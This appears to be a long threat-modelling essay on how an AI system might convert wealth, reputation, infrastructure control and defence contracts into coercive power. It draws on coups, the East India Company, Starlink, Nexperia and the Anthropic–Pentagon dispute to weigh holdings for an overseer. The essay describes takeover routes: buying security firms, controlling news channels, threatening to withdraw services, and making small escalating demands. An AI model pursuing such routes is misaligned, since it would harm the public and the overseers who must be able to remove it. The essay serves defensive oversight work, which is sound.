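The police arrested Khodorkovsky on 25 October 2003. Within a week, prosecutors had frozen roughly 40% of Yukos's shares. In April 2004 the tax ministry demanded about $3.5 billion for the year 2000, and a court barred Yukos from selling assets. Claims for later years raised the total above $20 billion. On 19 December 2004 the state auctioned the subsidiary that produced about 60% of Yukos's oil. An unknown company bought it for $9.35 billion, and the state oil firm Rosneft bought that company within days.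 According to *Right end, wrong means* (Lang, 2012), the tax litigation lasted two years and ended with the bankruptcy and liquidation of Yukos in 2006.

Yukos had the money to fight back in court. It filed for bankruptcy in Houston, where a judge ordered a temporary halt to the auction, and Western banks then withdrew their loan to the expected buyer, the state gas company Gazprom. The auction went ahead anyway. Yukos had also complained to the European Court of Human Rights in 2004, but the judges did not rule until 2011. The court's *European Court finds Russia did not misuse legal proceedings to destroy YUKOS* explains that they held by six votes to one that the company had too little time to prepare its case over the tax assessment for 2000. They did not accept that Russia had misused the proceedings to destroy the company.

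Part of the speed therefore came from denying Yukos a fair hearing, and a government that granted one would need longer to take a whole company. But the freeze on the shares took only five days, and a law-abiding state can often act that fast if a judge agrees. Khodorkovsky was also not trying to seize power and had built no armed force with his money. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly a state can take wealth away, but it provides little evidence of what he could have bought if he had started years earlier.

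### How the East India Company became a ruler

The English East India Company is the strongest counterexample to the claim that money is hard to convert into force. London merchants founded it in 1600 to trade in Asia. For about 150 years it employed a few hundred soldiers, mostly to guard its warehouses, but then its army grew very fast.

| Year | Approximate number of soldiers |
|---|---|
| 1750 | 3,000 |
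| 1763 | 26,000 |
| 1778 | 67,000 |
| About 1805 | 150,000 to 260,000, depending on who is counted |

Most of these soldiers were Indians whom the Company trained in European methods. By the end of this period, the Company ruled much of India and collected taxes there.

From 1661 onwards, Charles II's charters let the Company fortify its trading posts, raise troops, and make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. When it hired soldiers, nobody in London had grounds to treat this as a rebellion, as they would have if an ordinary merchant had recruited 3,000 armed men in Kent.

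Distance also helped, because a letter between London and Calcutta took around six months. The directors and the government often learned of a war after the Company's officers had fought it. The army was also no threat to London, which made it easier to tolerate.

The weakness of local rivals was probably the most important condition. In 1686 the Company, already rich and chartered, went to war with the Mughal Empire under the emperor Aurangzeb. It lost, and had to beg his pardon and pay a fine before it could trade again. By the 1750s the empire had broken up into competing states. At Plassey in 1757 Robert Clive, commanding about 3,000 of the Company's men, defeated the ruler of Bengal, who had perhaps 50,000. Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's own commanders, had secretly agreed to change sides in return for the throne, and kept his troops out of the fighting.

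In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for soldiers, and the soldiers conquered more land to tax. This matches the case in Gans's model where each gain in strength brings in more resources than it uses. The Company had traded for a century and a half without reaching that point.

Once the Company had an army, Britain was slow to take it away. The Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and had to borrow from the government, and Parliament used the opportunity to begin regulating it the following year. But the Crown didn't take over the Company's territory and army until 1858, after a rebellion that started among the Company's Bengal soldiers.

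The history suggests that a guard should give money more weight where the same conditions exist. A security firm directed by an AI system and licensed to carry weapons in a country whose government is collapsing would be much closer to the Company's position than an investment fund in a stable state. The licence is usually the easiest of these conditions for a government to change.

### What decides a coup

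Most attempts to seize a modern state come from inside its own armed forces, and the political scientist Naunihal Singh has studied what makes them succeed. His book *Seizing Power* (2014) combines a dataset of all the coup attempts he could find between 1950 and 2000 with close studies of seven attempts in Ghana and the failed Soviet coup of 1991, and he spent hundreds of hours on interviews. His definition of a coup attempt requires some part of the state's military, police or security forces to take part (quoted in full in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). An attempt succeeds if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different.

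Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which everyone has a reason to do what the others are doing (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers try to join whoever they expect to win. Older views treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger and more skilful side wins, or as an election, in which officers back the side they agree with. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that many of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They were thinking of their own interests and their duty to their soldiers. This helps explain why coups are rarely bloody, since officers don't want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause.

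A short inequality can express the officer's choice. Let q be the chance he gives the plotters, x the harm he suffers if he joins them and they lose, and y the harm he suffers if he opposes them and they win. He joins when

q·y > (1 − q)·x, or equivalently q > x / (x + y)

If both mistakes are equally bad, he joins once he thinks the plotters are more likely than not to win. If a failed plotter hangs while a defeated loyalist only loses his job, x might be nine times y, and he would need to be 90% sure that the plotters will win. His opinion of the government isn't part of the formula. The strength of the two sides affects his decision only by changing q, which depends largely on what he thinks the other officers will do.

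Singh's most striking case is the Soviet coup of 1991, which failed even though the top of the military supported it. By his account, Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that anyone would obey them and cancelled their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

### Success by rank, and overall

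Singh sorted coup attempts by their leaders' rank and found that the chance of success rises with rank. His top group is usually generals, the middle is majors to colonels, who command the fighting units, and the bottom is everyone up to captain. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in their own data on 477 attempts, but they sorted leaders by whether they belonged to the political elite. Officers in that elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for other officers.

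Singh's explanation is that senior officers have the connections and standing to make a coup look already decided. The correlation doesn't prove this, because higher rank may simply bring more hard power, as Sutton (2016) points out in a review of the book, also titled *Seizing Power*.

People with more to lose may also wait for better odds. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models plotters who move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects their balance of risk and reward. By the same logic, a defence minister with a comfortable lawful alternative would wait for better odds than a bitter captain might accept. This difference could explain some of the gap between 76% and 29%. In that case, a guard who used the raw rates to weight holdings would exaggerate the value of rank.

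Across all ranks, about half of coup attempts succeed. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced the best-known dataset, which Powell and Thyne have kept up to date. It covers illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the executive. An attempt counts as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

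| Dataset | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |

A larger count, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, lists 472 realised coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54%. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Including them lowers the rate to 41%, and nobody knows how many other plots left no trace. Coups have become rarer in recent decades, but Africa in Fact's *Why coups persist in Africa* reports that attempts in Powell and Thyne's data now succeed more often than they used to.

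These figures cover people who already had a place inside the state. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) examined 474 coups from 1950 to 2020 and found that civilians led only a few. This is limited evidence that wealth alone is a weak route to power, because of how coup datasets define their cases. Powell and Thyne's definition leaves out people with no position in the state, and Singh's leaves out attacks by mercenaries, so a rich outsider who hired an army would not appear in either dataset, whether he won or lost.

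### The Wagner mutiny

Yevgeny Prigozhin came close to being that outsider. He was a businessman who ran the Wagner Group, a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine. In June 2023 he turned it against Russia's military leadership. His fighters took the southern city of Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow against limited resistance before he called off the advance.

Brian Klaas, who has interviewed coup plotters and generals in several countries, writes in *Why the Russian Coup Plot Failed* (The Garden of Forking Paths), "Coup plots succeed when they look like they will succeed." Prigozhin had armed men and an open road, but no general or leading politician announced support for him. Hardly anyone rushed to defend Putin either. People waited to see who would win, as we would expect from Singh's theory. Klaas thinks a few prominent defections might have set off others, allowing Prigozhin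 to take power or at least force Putin to give in.

The mutiny isn't a clean test of the theory. Prigozhin said he had no intention of toppling Putin, and by one account he retreated because Putin threatened his family. Putin had also prepared for trouble by setting rival armed groups against each other and paying some units extra for their loyalty, so Wagner might have lost a battle for Moscow even if the bystanders had wavered.

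Wagner is also a doubtful example of private wealth turning into force. Putin said after the group's mutiny that the state had fully funded it. Like the East India Company, Prigozhin built his army with a government's permission, but he also relied largely on that government's money.

A reader commenting on Klaas's article suggested that Prigozhin was acting defensively. The defence ministry had been reducing his independence for months, and he knew what had happened to Khodorkovsky, so he had a reason to use Wagner while he still had it. If this is right, trying to take away a dangerous holding can provoke its use. Khodorkovsky could not use his shares that way, which is another reason to consider money safer than an armed force.

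### How much a good name is worth if beliefs decide

Singh's theory is a problem for any ranking that puts weapons at the top and reputation near the bottom. If officers join the side they expect to win, changing their expectations may achieve more than buying more weapons.

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose plotters command 10 of a country's 100 units of armed force. Under the contest function, their chance of winning is 10² / (10² + 90²), or about 1%. If another 40 units come to believe that the plotters are winning and join them, the sides are equal and the chance rises to 50%. Each unit that changes sides counts twice, because it strengthens the plotters and weakens the government. If wealth has a weight of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the plotters would need 800 units of it to reach the same chance without any defections.

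People who stay out of the fight can matter as much as those who join. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute who studies how a small group could use AI to stage a coup, said in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP that a coup by even a tenth of the military could succeed if the rest wrongly believed that everyone else backed the new leader. In an example with 100 units, 10 of them in the plot, the plotters win without a battle if the other 90 stay in barracks, but have only a 4% chance of winning if just 40 do.

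Control of broadcasting matters for the same reason. Singh argues that plotters try to capture the main radio or television station to convince other officers that the coup has already succeeded. His critics have found cases where this wasn't enough. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, CNN Türk and a leading newspaper, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, but the coup still collapsed. President Erdoğan reached the public through a mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast can't decide the outcome in a country with so many channels. Henri Barkey, whom Young (2017) interviewed a year after the attempt, gave more weight to incompetence. He said there were too few soldiers, many of them didn't seem to know why they were there, and the state television station they took had a small audience.

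Having many news channels protects a government only if the channels are independent. If one AI system wrote or selected the news for most of them, its position would be closer to that of a country's only radio station in 1960. A guard should therefore record control over news and official communications as a separate holding, and give it more weight than the general reputation of the company that provides the system.

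A good reputation among customers differs from the standing that makes soldiers obey. Orbach's historical cases from Japan and Germany show how specific that standing can be, since in both countries everyone knew whom everyone else would obey. In February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and for some hours their sympathisers in the high command seemed to be winning. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. The officers regarded him as divine, so nobody who mattered could support the rebels any longer. In Germany in July 1944, the conspirators against Hitler assured other officers that the whole army was with them, but this stopped being believable once people learned that he was alive.

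Orbach uses these cases against Singh's claim that ideology hardly matters. They are still compatible with the broader idea of a coordination game, since ideology affected what each officer expected the others to do. They also suggest that an AI system with an excellent reputation for honest bookkeeping would gain little from it in a coup, because officers might trust its accounts completely and still doubt that the others would take its orders. The system would do better behind a human leader whom the officers already respected, but that leader would then be a powerful human link.

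An AI system can also lose its good reputation by using it for coercion. People trust a well-regarded system partly because it has never threatened anyone, so the first threat would destroy much of that trust. Its reputation for competence might survive, and fear could replace some of the goodwill, but reputation would still convert into coercive control less readily than a weapons contract would.

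In a stable country, money and a good reputation among customers still belong near the bottom of the ranking. Standing among armed people and control over what they hear should be weighted much more heavily when the holder or an ally also has some force. Without any force, officers have no visible side to join, so the effects of standing and force multiply each other.

### What wealth can buy

Money can buy holdings with higher weights. An AI system that manages a fund could buy a security firm, a stake in a weapons maker or capacity on a satellite network through ordinary purchases. In the earlier example, 20 units of wealth gave a chance of success of 0.0004. If that wealth could buy 10 units of security systems, the usable force would rise from 2 to 20 and the chance of success would rise about a hundredfold, to 0.04. The low weight for money therefore assumes that sellers and regulators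 often refuse such purchases. If anyone with enough cash could buy a security contractor within a week, a large bank balance would be nearly as dangerous as the contractor.

Removal also gets harder after the purchase. Freezing an account stops the money still in it, but doesn't recover a control room the buyer has already taken over. The best time to intervene is during negotiations, and disclosure rules can help if they reveal the real buyer by then. A large fund that has bought nothing unusual needs less attention than a small one that keeps buying licences to guard public buildings.

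Wealth can also pay people to act. An AI system without machines to act for it needs people to guard a gate, move equipment or sign for a delivery, and most of these jobs are legal. Governments also rely on pay, as Putin did with his favoured units. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* treats a government's shrinking ability to pay its military as a warning sign of a coup. An outsider with money could do the most harm in such a country, because unpaid soldiers have a reason to listen to someone else who offers to pay them.

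A guard who took the job for the salary may leave when his employer asks him to commit a crime. Like the officer, he has to choose between the likely winner and the likely loser, and a month's pay is poor compensation for a prison sentence. Higher pay can attract people who accept more risk, but large payments to many strangers are hard to keep secret. Money works better when each person's task looks harmless and nobody has to agree to the whole plan.

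## Infrastructure and defence supplies

An AI system that already runs a service people depend on can threaten them without buying anything first. It only has to say that the service will stop. Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic explains which services give this power, namely those with concentrated supply and few substitutes. A short formula helps to estimate how long the power lasts:

W = min(R, M) − B

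W is the number of days on which the holder can do real harm, R is the replacement time, M is the removal time, and B is how long users can manage on stocks, backup equipment or manual work. Suppose the holding in the earlier example, with a replacement time of 90 days and a removal time of 10, is a port. If the city behind it has food for 3 days, whoever runs the port can cause a week of hunger. If the city has food for 14 days, W is negative, because the state will have reopened the port before the food runs out. A negative W weakens a threat but does not make it harmless, because people may still panic on the first day.

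### Seeing what passes and blocking it

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states get this kind of power from international networks. Money, messages and goods tend to flow through a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by connecting where most others are already connected. One hub is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A bank that dislikes SWIFT gains little by leaving on its own, because the banks it deals with will stay.

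Farrell and Newman call the use of such a network for coercion "weaponized interdependence". They distinguish the panopticon effect, which is the ability to see what passes through a hub, from the chokepoint effect, which is the ability to keep others from using it. To achieve either, a state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic laws that let it use that authority. The United States and its European allies can do both with SWIFT if they agree. The United States can see a great deal on the internet, but it lacks the institutions to order another country cut off.

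Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected dependence within networks to be mostly mutual, and gaps in power between countries to shrink as new hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman criticise this view and argue that hubs last for years once they have formed. But they also describe how Germany developed wireless in response to Britain's dominance of undersea telegraph cables before the First World War. Using a chokepoint, or just being known to have one, gives others a reason to build around it.

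*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the condition more broadly, to cover any actor that can exploit its position in a network. That would include an AI system running a hub under contract, but such a system would be in a weaker position than a state. Governments with authority over SWIFT decide whom to cut off for political reasons and tell its managers to do it. An AI system that ran a hub inside the country it hoped to control would face that country's courts and police, while a foreign country that relied on the same hub would find it much harder to take the hub away.

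The panopticon effect would make any force an AI system had more effective, though it coerces nobody by itself. For example, a system that schedules fuel deliveries for an army has data on which bases are running low.

### Starlink and Dragon

The American rocket company SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, runs Starlink, a satellite network that provides internet access almost anywhere. Ukraine's government asked for the service on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded, and Musk said the same day that it was active. Ukrainian units came to rely on it to fly drones and direct artillery.

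In September 2022, Ukrainian naval drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered the coverage turned off. He later corrected this, saying that there had been no coverage near Crimea and that Musk had refused an urgent request to extend it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown in late September 2022 in areas including Kherson, where Ukraine was advancing. According to its sources, at least a hundred terminals lost service and an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine retook the town in November 2022.

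These episodes affected particular operations within hours. On 24 July 2025, a software failure took down the whole Starlink network for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian commanders reported lost connections along the front. The outage showed how little backup users had. Russian troops had also been using Starlink, through smuggled terminals. In early February 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government began to allow only registered terminals, which cut off many Russian units.

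Replacing Starlink was slow. In April 2025 the European operator Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, compared with roughly 50,000 for Starlink. Ukraine also could not take over the network, because SpaceX is an American company and the satellites are in orbit. In the formula, B was close to zero for a drone pilot, and both R and M were very long. This is about as strong as denial gets, and one man could apparently order it. Even so, it determined where Ukraine could attack but did not make Ukraine obey anyone.

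On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was then the only American vehicle regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station, and the alternative was Russia's Soyuz. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, no flight stopped, and he won no visible concession.

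The government also made little progress on its own threat. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them vital to the Defense Department and NASA. The government's dependence on SpaceX protected the company from removal more than it helped the company gain anything new.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used the 1952 Goods Availability Act to give himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He feared that Wingtech would move production capacity and knowledge out of Europe. The next day an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and within a week it had put nearly all the shares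 under independent management.

Legally, removal took about a week. But most of Nexperia's chips went to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for finishing, and China banned exports from the plant on 4 October. The Chinese unit stopped taking instructions from the head office in Nijmegen, which stopped sending it silicon wafers. Carmakers had only a few weeks' stock, and Honda cut production in North America. China began to allow some exports again in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The court's measures remained in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation into the company's management.

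The Dutch state could take control of Nexperia's offices, shares and European factories, but not its plant in Dongguan, and carmakers noticed that first. It is therefore useful for a guard to know where an AI-run supplier's last indispensable step takes place. Early removal can also cause harm. Nexperia was delivering chips normally until the government stepped in to prevent a future shortage, and the intervention triggered an actual shortage.

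### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The clearest test of an AI supplier's leverage is a dispute that began in contract negotiations between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not been written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

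On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a firm out of sensitive military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models without the restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that the label would treat the company as a danger to national security, while compelling supply would treat it as essential. A government may well want both powers over a supplier that it depends on but distrusts.

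Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Replacing the contract was much faster than replacing the software. A memorandum of 5 March gave the department's units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. iXBT's *Угроза нацбезопасности США почти устранена* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the official in charge, said in late August that over 90% was gone and the rest would follow by the end of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) gives a similar date for classified work, which was apparently the hardest part. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu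 z AI* relays BBC reporting that Claude was still supporting intelligence work and operations against Iran a week before the department announced that it had stopped. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for sorting intelligence, and the Georgetown analyst Lauren Kahn told the BBC that such tools are hard to remove once integrated.

By October, a spokesperson had confirmed that the Department of Defense no longer used Anthropic products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The phase-out took about seven months, with a fixed deadline, several willing rivals and the president's backing.

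Anthropic had much less leverage than seven months of wartime dependence would suggest, mainly because it couldn't switch anything off. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it. The restrictions were written terms with no technical enforcement. A delivered model works like a stockpile, so B in the formula is the length of time the model stays useful, which was long enough to cover the search for a substitute. Anthropic also didn't threaten to leave the department without a supplier, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. The result might have been different if the department had reached Claude through computers that Anthropic ran itself.

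Two courts disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, largely because they applied different laws. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) records. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and that the procurement law in that case covers sabotage by an adversary, of which there was no evidence. On 25 September the Washington court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the 2018 law in the second case as requiring no bad motive,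 only a reasonable fear by the department that the model might fail it during an operation.

The second ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, but the department can keep Claude out while the company seeks a rehearing. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

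The majority's reasoning matters more than the verdict to anyone guarding against an AI system. The judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that make it decline certain tasks, and they accepted the fear that the company might design a model to refuse work the department considered authorised (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Such a model could refuse without anyone operating a switch. The same reasoning applies to a model with aims of its own, which could do its work well or badly inside the system even if its maker had no access. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before they use it, which is a real safeguard, but a test covers only the situations that its designers thought to include.

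### How long replacement takes across an economy

A single department with a deadline is a favourable case for removing an AI model. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies that build on Chinese AI models with downloadable weights (the files that make up a model). According to The Record, the report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and warns that removing the models later would take years.

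That estimate is a warning from politicians who want to promote American models, and nobody has measured it. It is still plausible, given that the Pentagon needed seven months even though it could give orders. Thousands of firms would each have to find every product that contains such a model, test a substitute and pay for the work, and many would wait to see whether the rules changed again.

The Chinese developers have less leverage than the time needed to replace their models suggests, because a company that has downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever the developer does, just as the Pentagon could keep running Claude. The leverage would lie with the model itself if many firms relied on the same one and its copies all behaved badly in the same circumstances. Those who depend on a service should therefore ask separately how long it would take to leave and whether anyone can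 make them leave.

### Military usefulness as a defence

The administration that expelled Anthropic went to court to protect another AI supplier, xAI. Musk merged his company xAI into SpaceX in February 2026. It powers its data centres near Memphis partly with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. On 14 April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued, claiming that xAI was running 27 turbines without the required air pollution permits. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case.

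The US Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) relies on a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. It quotes him as saying that xAI's Grok is one of only three advanced models suitable for critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. Stanley credited Grok with helping American forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. He also compared xAI's data centres to munitions factories, according to Anews' *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (2026).

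The statement confirms that the military uses Grok, but it is weaker evidence of how much the strikes depended on it. In the sentence Anews quotes, Stanley says that the Maven system's workflows made the strikes possible, but *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) observes that Stanley did not explain what Grok did in them. The government acknowledged in March that Claude was also in use, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). Stanley also had a reason to make the supplier sound irreplaceable, because the statement was written to help win a lawsuit.

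xAI then made the argument itself. On 12 October it told a federal appeals court that the military relied on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026)). The appeals court declined to pause the case, since the trial judge had not yet ruled, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. On 19 October that judge, Debra Brown, let the government join the case but not end it. She wrote that she did not consider its national security concerns relevant, as Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports. On 30 October she rejected xAI's own request for dismissal.

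The military argument has failed in court so far, but the turbines were still running. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) counted 69 of them in October. State regulators, who hold that the turbines need no permit, had given some of them five extra months. At the end of October, Brown had not decided whether to order the turbines stopped while the case continues (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). A month later, the government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026). Lawsuits are often slow, so the military argument may not have caused the delay.

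Nothing in the case suggests that xAI threatened anyone. But the time needed to remove a supplier also depends on who inside the state would object. A supplier that the armed forces value has a ministry to argue for keeping it, and each rival the ministry expels makes the remaining suppliers harder to replace. Stanley could say "one of just three" partly because so few companies qualify. Usefulness alone didn't protect Anthropic, since Hegseth broke with its executives three days after praising its models to them. A supplier needs political favour as well, and it can lose that within a week.

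The merger also put Starlink, Dragon and a model used in targeting under one company. An official who wanted to take one of these from the company would have to consider what might happen to the other two.

### What AI systems run in 2026

Much of this matters more because AI systems do more than write reports. Their authority varies greatly between industries, and in most it is narrower than the word "runs" suggests.

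**Electricity grids** have used optimisation software for decades to choose which power stations should operate. Newer AI systems forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and some decide when large batteries charge and sell. In 2025 the American grid operator PJM began working with Google on AI for an administrative task, speeding up new power plants' applications to connect to the grid. People in control rooms still supervise the flow of power. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia and several allies, advises keeping people in charge of decisions. It also warns against using language models to make safety decisions in equipment that controls physical processes.

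**Telecoms** networks are more automated. Software already adjusts radio signals, reroutes traffic and puts equipment into sleep mode at night without human approval. The industry body TM Forum grades networks from 0, fully manual, to 5, fully autonomous. Several large operators are aiming for level 4, though usually for particular tasks rather than the whole network. At that level, the network handles most situations itself.

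Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had a million robots in its warehouses and that an AI model called DeepFleet coordinated their movements. Automated port terminals also move containers with few people on the quay. These logistics systems come closest to direct control of physical things, but each operates only on one company's sites.

**Defence production** mostly uses AI for planning. In December 2025 the US Navy announced a $448 million programme with the software company Palantir to speed up shipbuilding. A trial at the submarine builder Electric Boat cut a planning task from 160 hours of manual work to less than ten minutes. In the military, Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (fragments of words) a day on the top-secret network, according to Terrill's report, for purposes including targeting, readiness and recruitment.

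People can come to depend on an AI system even if it only advises. If the shipyard stopped trusting its software, somebody would have to do the 160 hours of work by hand again, and after a few years there might be nobody left who knew how. The number of people who still know how is worth recording every year, because a contract will not show it falling. In 2026 that number is still large in most control rooms.

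### Why cutting people off often fails

**Manual fallback** can work well. In June 2017 malware destroyed most of the computer systems of Maersk, which then carried close to a fifth of the world's container trade. Its chairman later said that staff had handled the business by hand for ten days while engineers rebuilt the systems, and that volume had dropped by only about 20%. Maersk had thousands of experienced employees who knew where each ship was supposed to go. A company that had automated those jobs from the start could not have done the same.

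Governments also have emergency powers. About 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike on 3 August 1981, and two days later President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had not joined the strike kept most flights going, but rebuilding the workforce took years. The controllers were right that they were hard to replace, but they misjudged the government's willingness to accept the disruption.

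Such powers have limits, even in wartime. President Truman seized the American steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because no law authorized the seizure. The California ruling for Anthropic is a more recent example. A government with a suitable law, as the Dutch had, can act overnight, while one that has to improvise its authority may lose time in court. Either way, the order's effect depends on the people available to carry it out. Reagan had supervisors who could guide aircraft, and he would have had to negotiate if software had replaced them too.

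**Second suppliers** shorten the replacement time if they are independent and already connected. Two contractors that rely on the same AI model are not independent. The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude within hours, but signing an agreement with OpenAI did not integrate its models into Maven. A second supplier that has never handled any of the work can't yet be relied on as a backup.

The last limit is that denying people electricity or other supplies does not necessarily make them obey. Russia has bombed Ukraine's power stations every winter since 2022 without making the country surrender. Economic sanctions are a milder form of denial, and the political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) that they rarely extract major concessions. Of 40 cases that an earlier study had counted as successes, he accepted only five.

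This evidence has limits. Pape's standard was strict, and such lists tend to omit threats that work without being carried out. Sanctions also take effect slowly, while a city's water can stop in an hour. A small demand, such as delaying an inspection or renewing a contract, might well succeed where a demand for the government's resignation would unite the country against whoever made it. An AI system could use a series of small demands to improve its position long before it attempted a seizure, and each might look like ordinary hard bargaining.

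### Scores on the five questions

| Question | Infrastructure | Defence supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion time | Minutes to days if the AI system has the controls, months or more if it only advises | Minutes for a service the supplier hosts, weeks or months for parts and maintenance, because forces have stocks |
| Human links | Few at automated sites, otherwise control-room staff and field crews | Many, including technicians, contract officers and commanders, but few if the supplier can change software remotely |
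| Replacement time | Hours where people can work by hand, years for a satellite network | Hours to sign with a rival, months or years to replace integrated software |
| Removal time | Days on paper, weeks or months in practice, perhaps never if a vital part is abroad | Days on paper, about seven months for Claude, longer if the armed forces protect the supplier |
| Denial or command | Denial | Mostly denial, close to command where the supplier controls what weapons do |

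Both kinds of holding convert much faster than money, and they also score worse for the guard on replacement. How much they would help a seizure depends on what else the holder has. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the defender's force was 100, and 20 units of wealth gave the holder a usable force of 2. If that holder also has a defence contract that lets it disable half of the defender's force, its chance of success rises from 0.0004 to 0.0016, the same increase it would get from 20 more units of wealth. For a holder with 20 units of security systems, the same contract has the same effect as 400 more units of wealth.

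Control of civil infrastructure adds less coercive power, because armies have their own generators, fuel and radios. If a blackout weakens the defender by only a tenth, the holder with the security systems goes from 0.14 to about 0.16, a gain worth about 44 units of wealth. The holder with only money gains the equivalent of about two units. Infrastructure should have a higher weight in a country whose army buys its power, communications and transport from the same companies as civilians, as many armies increasingly do.

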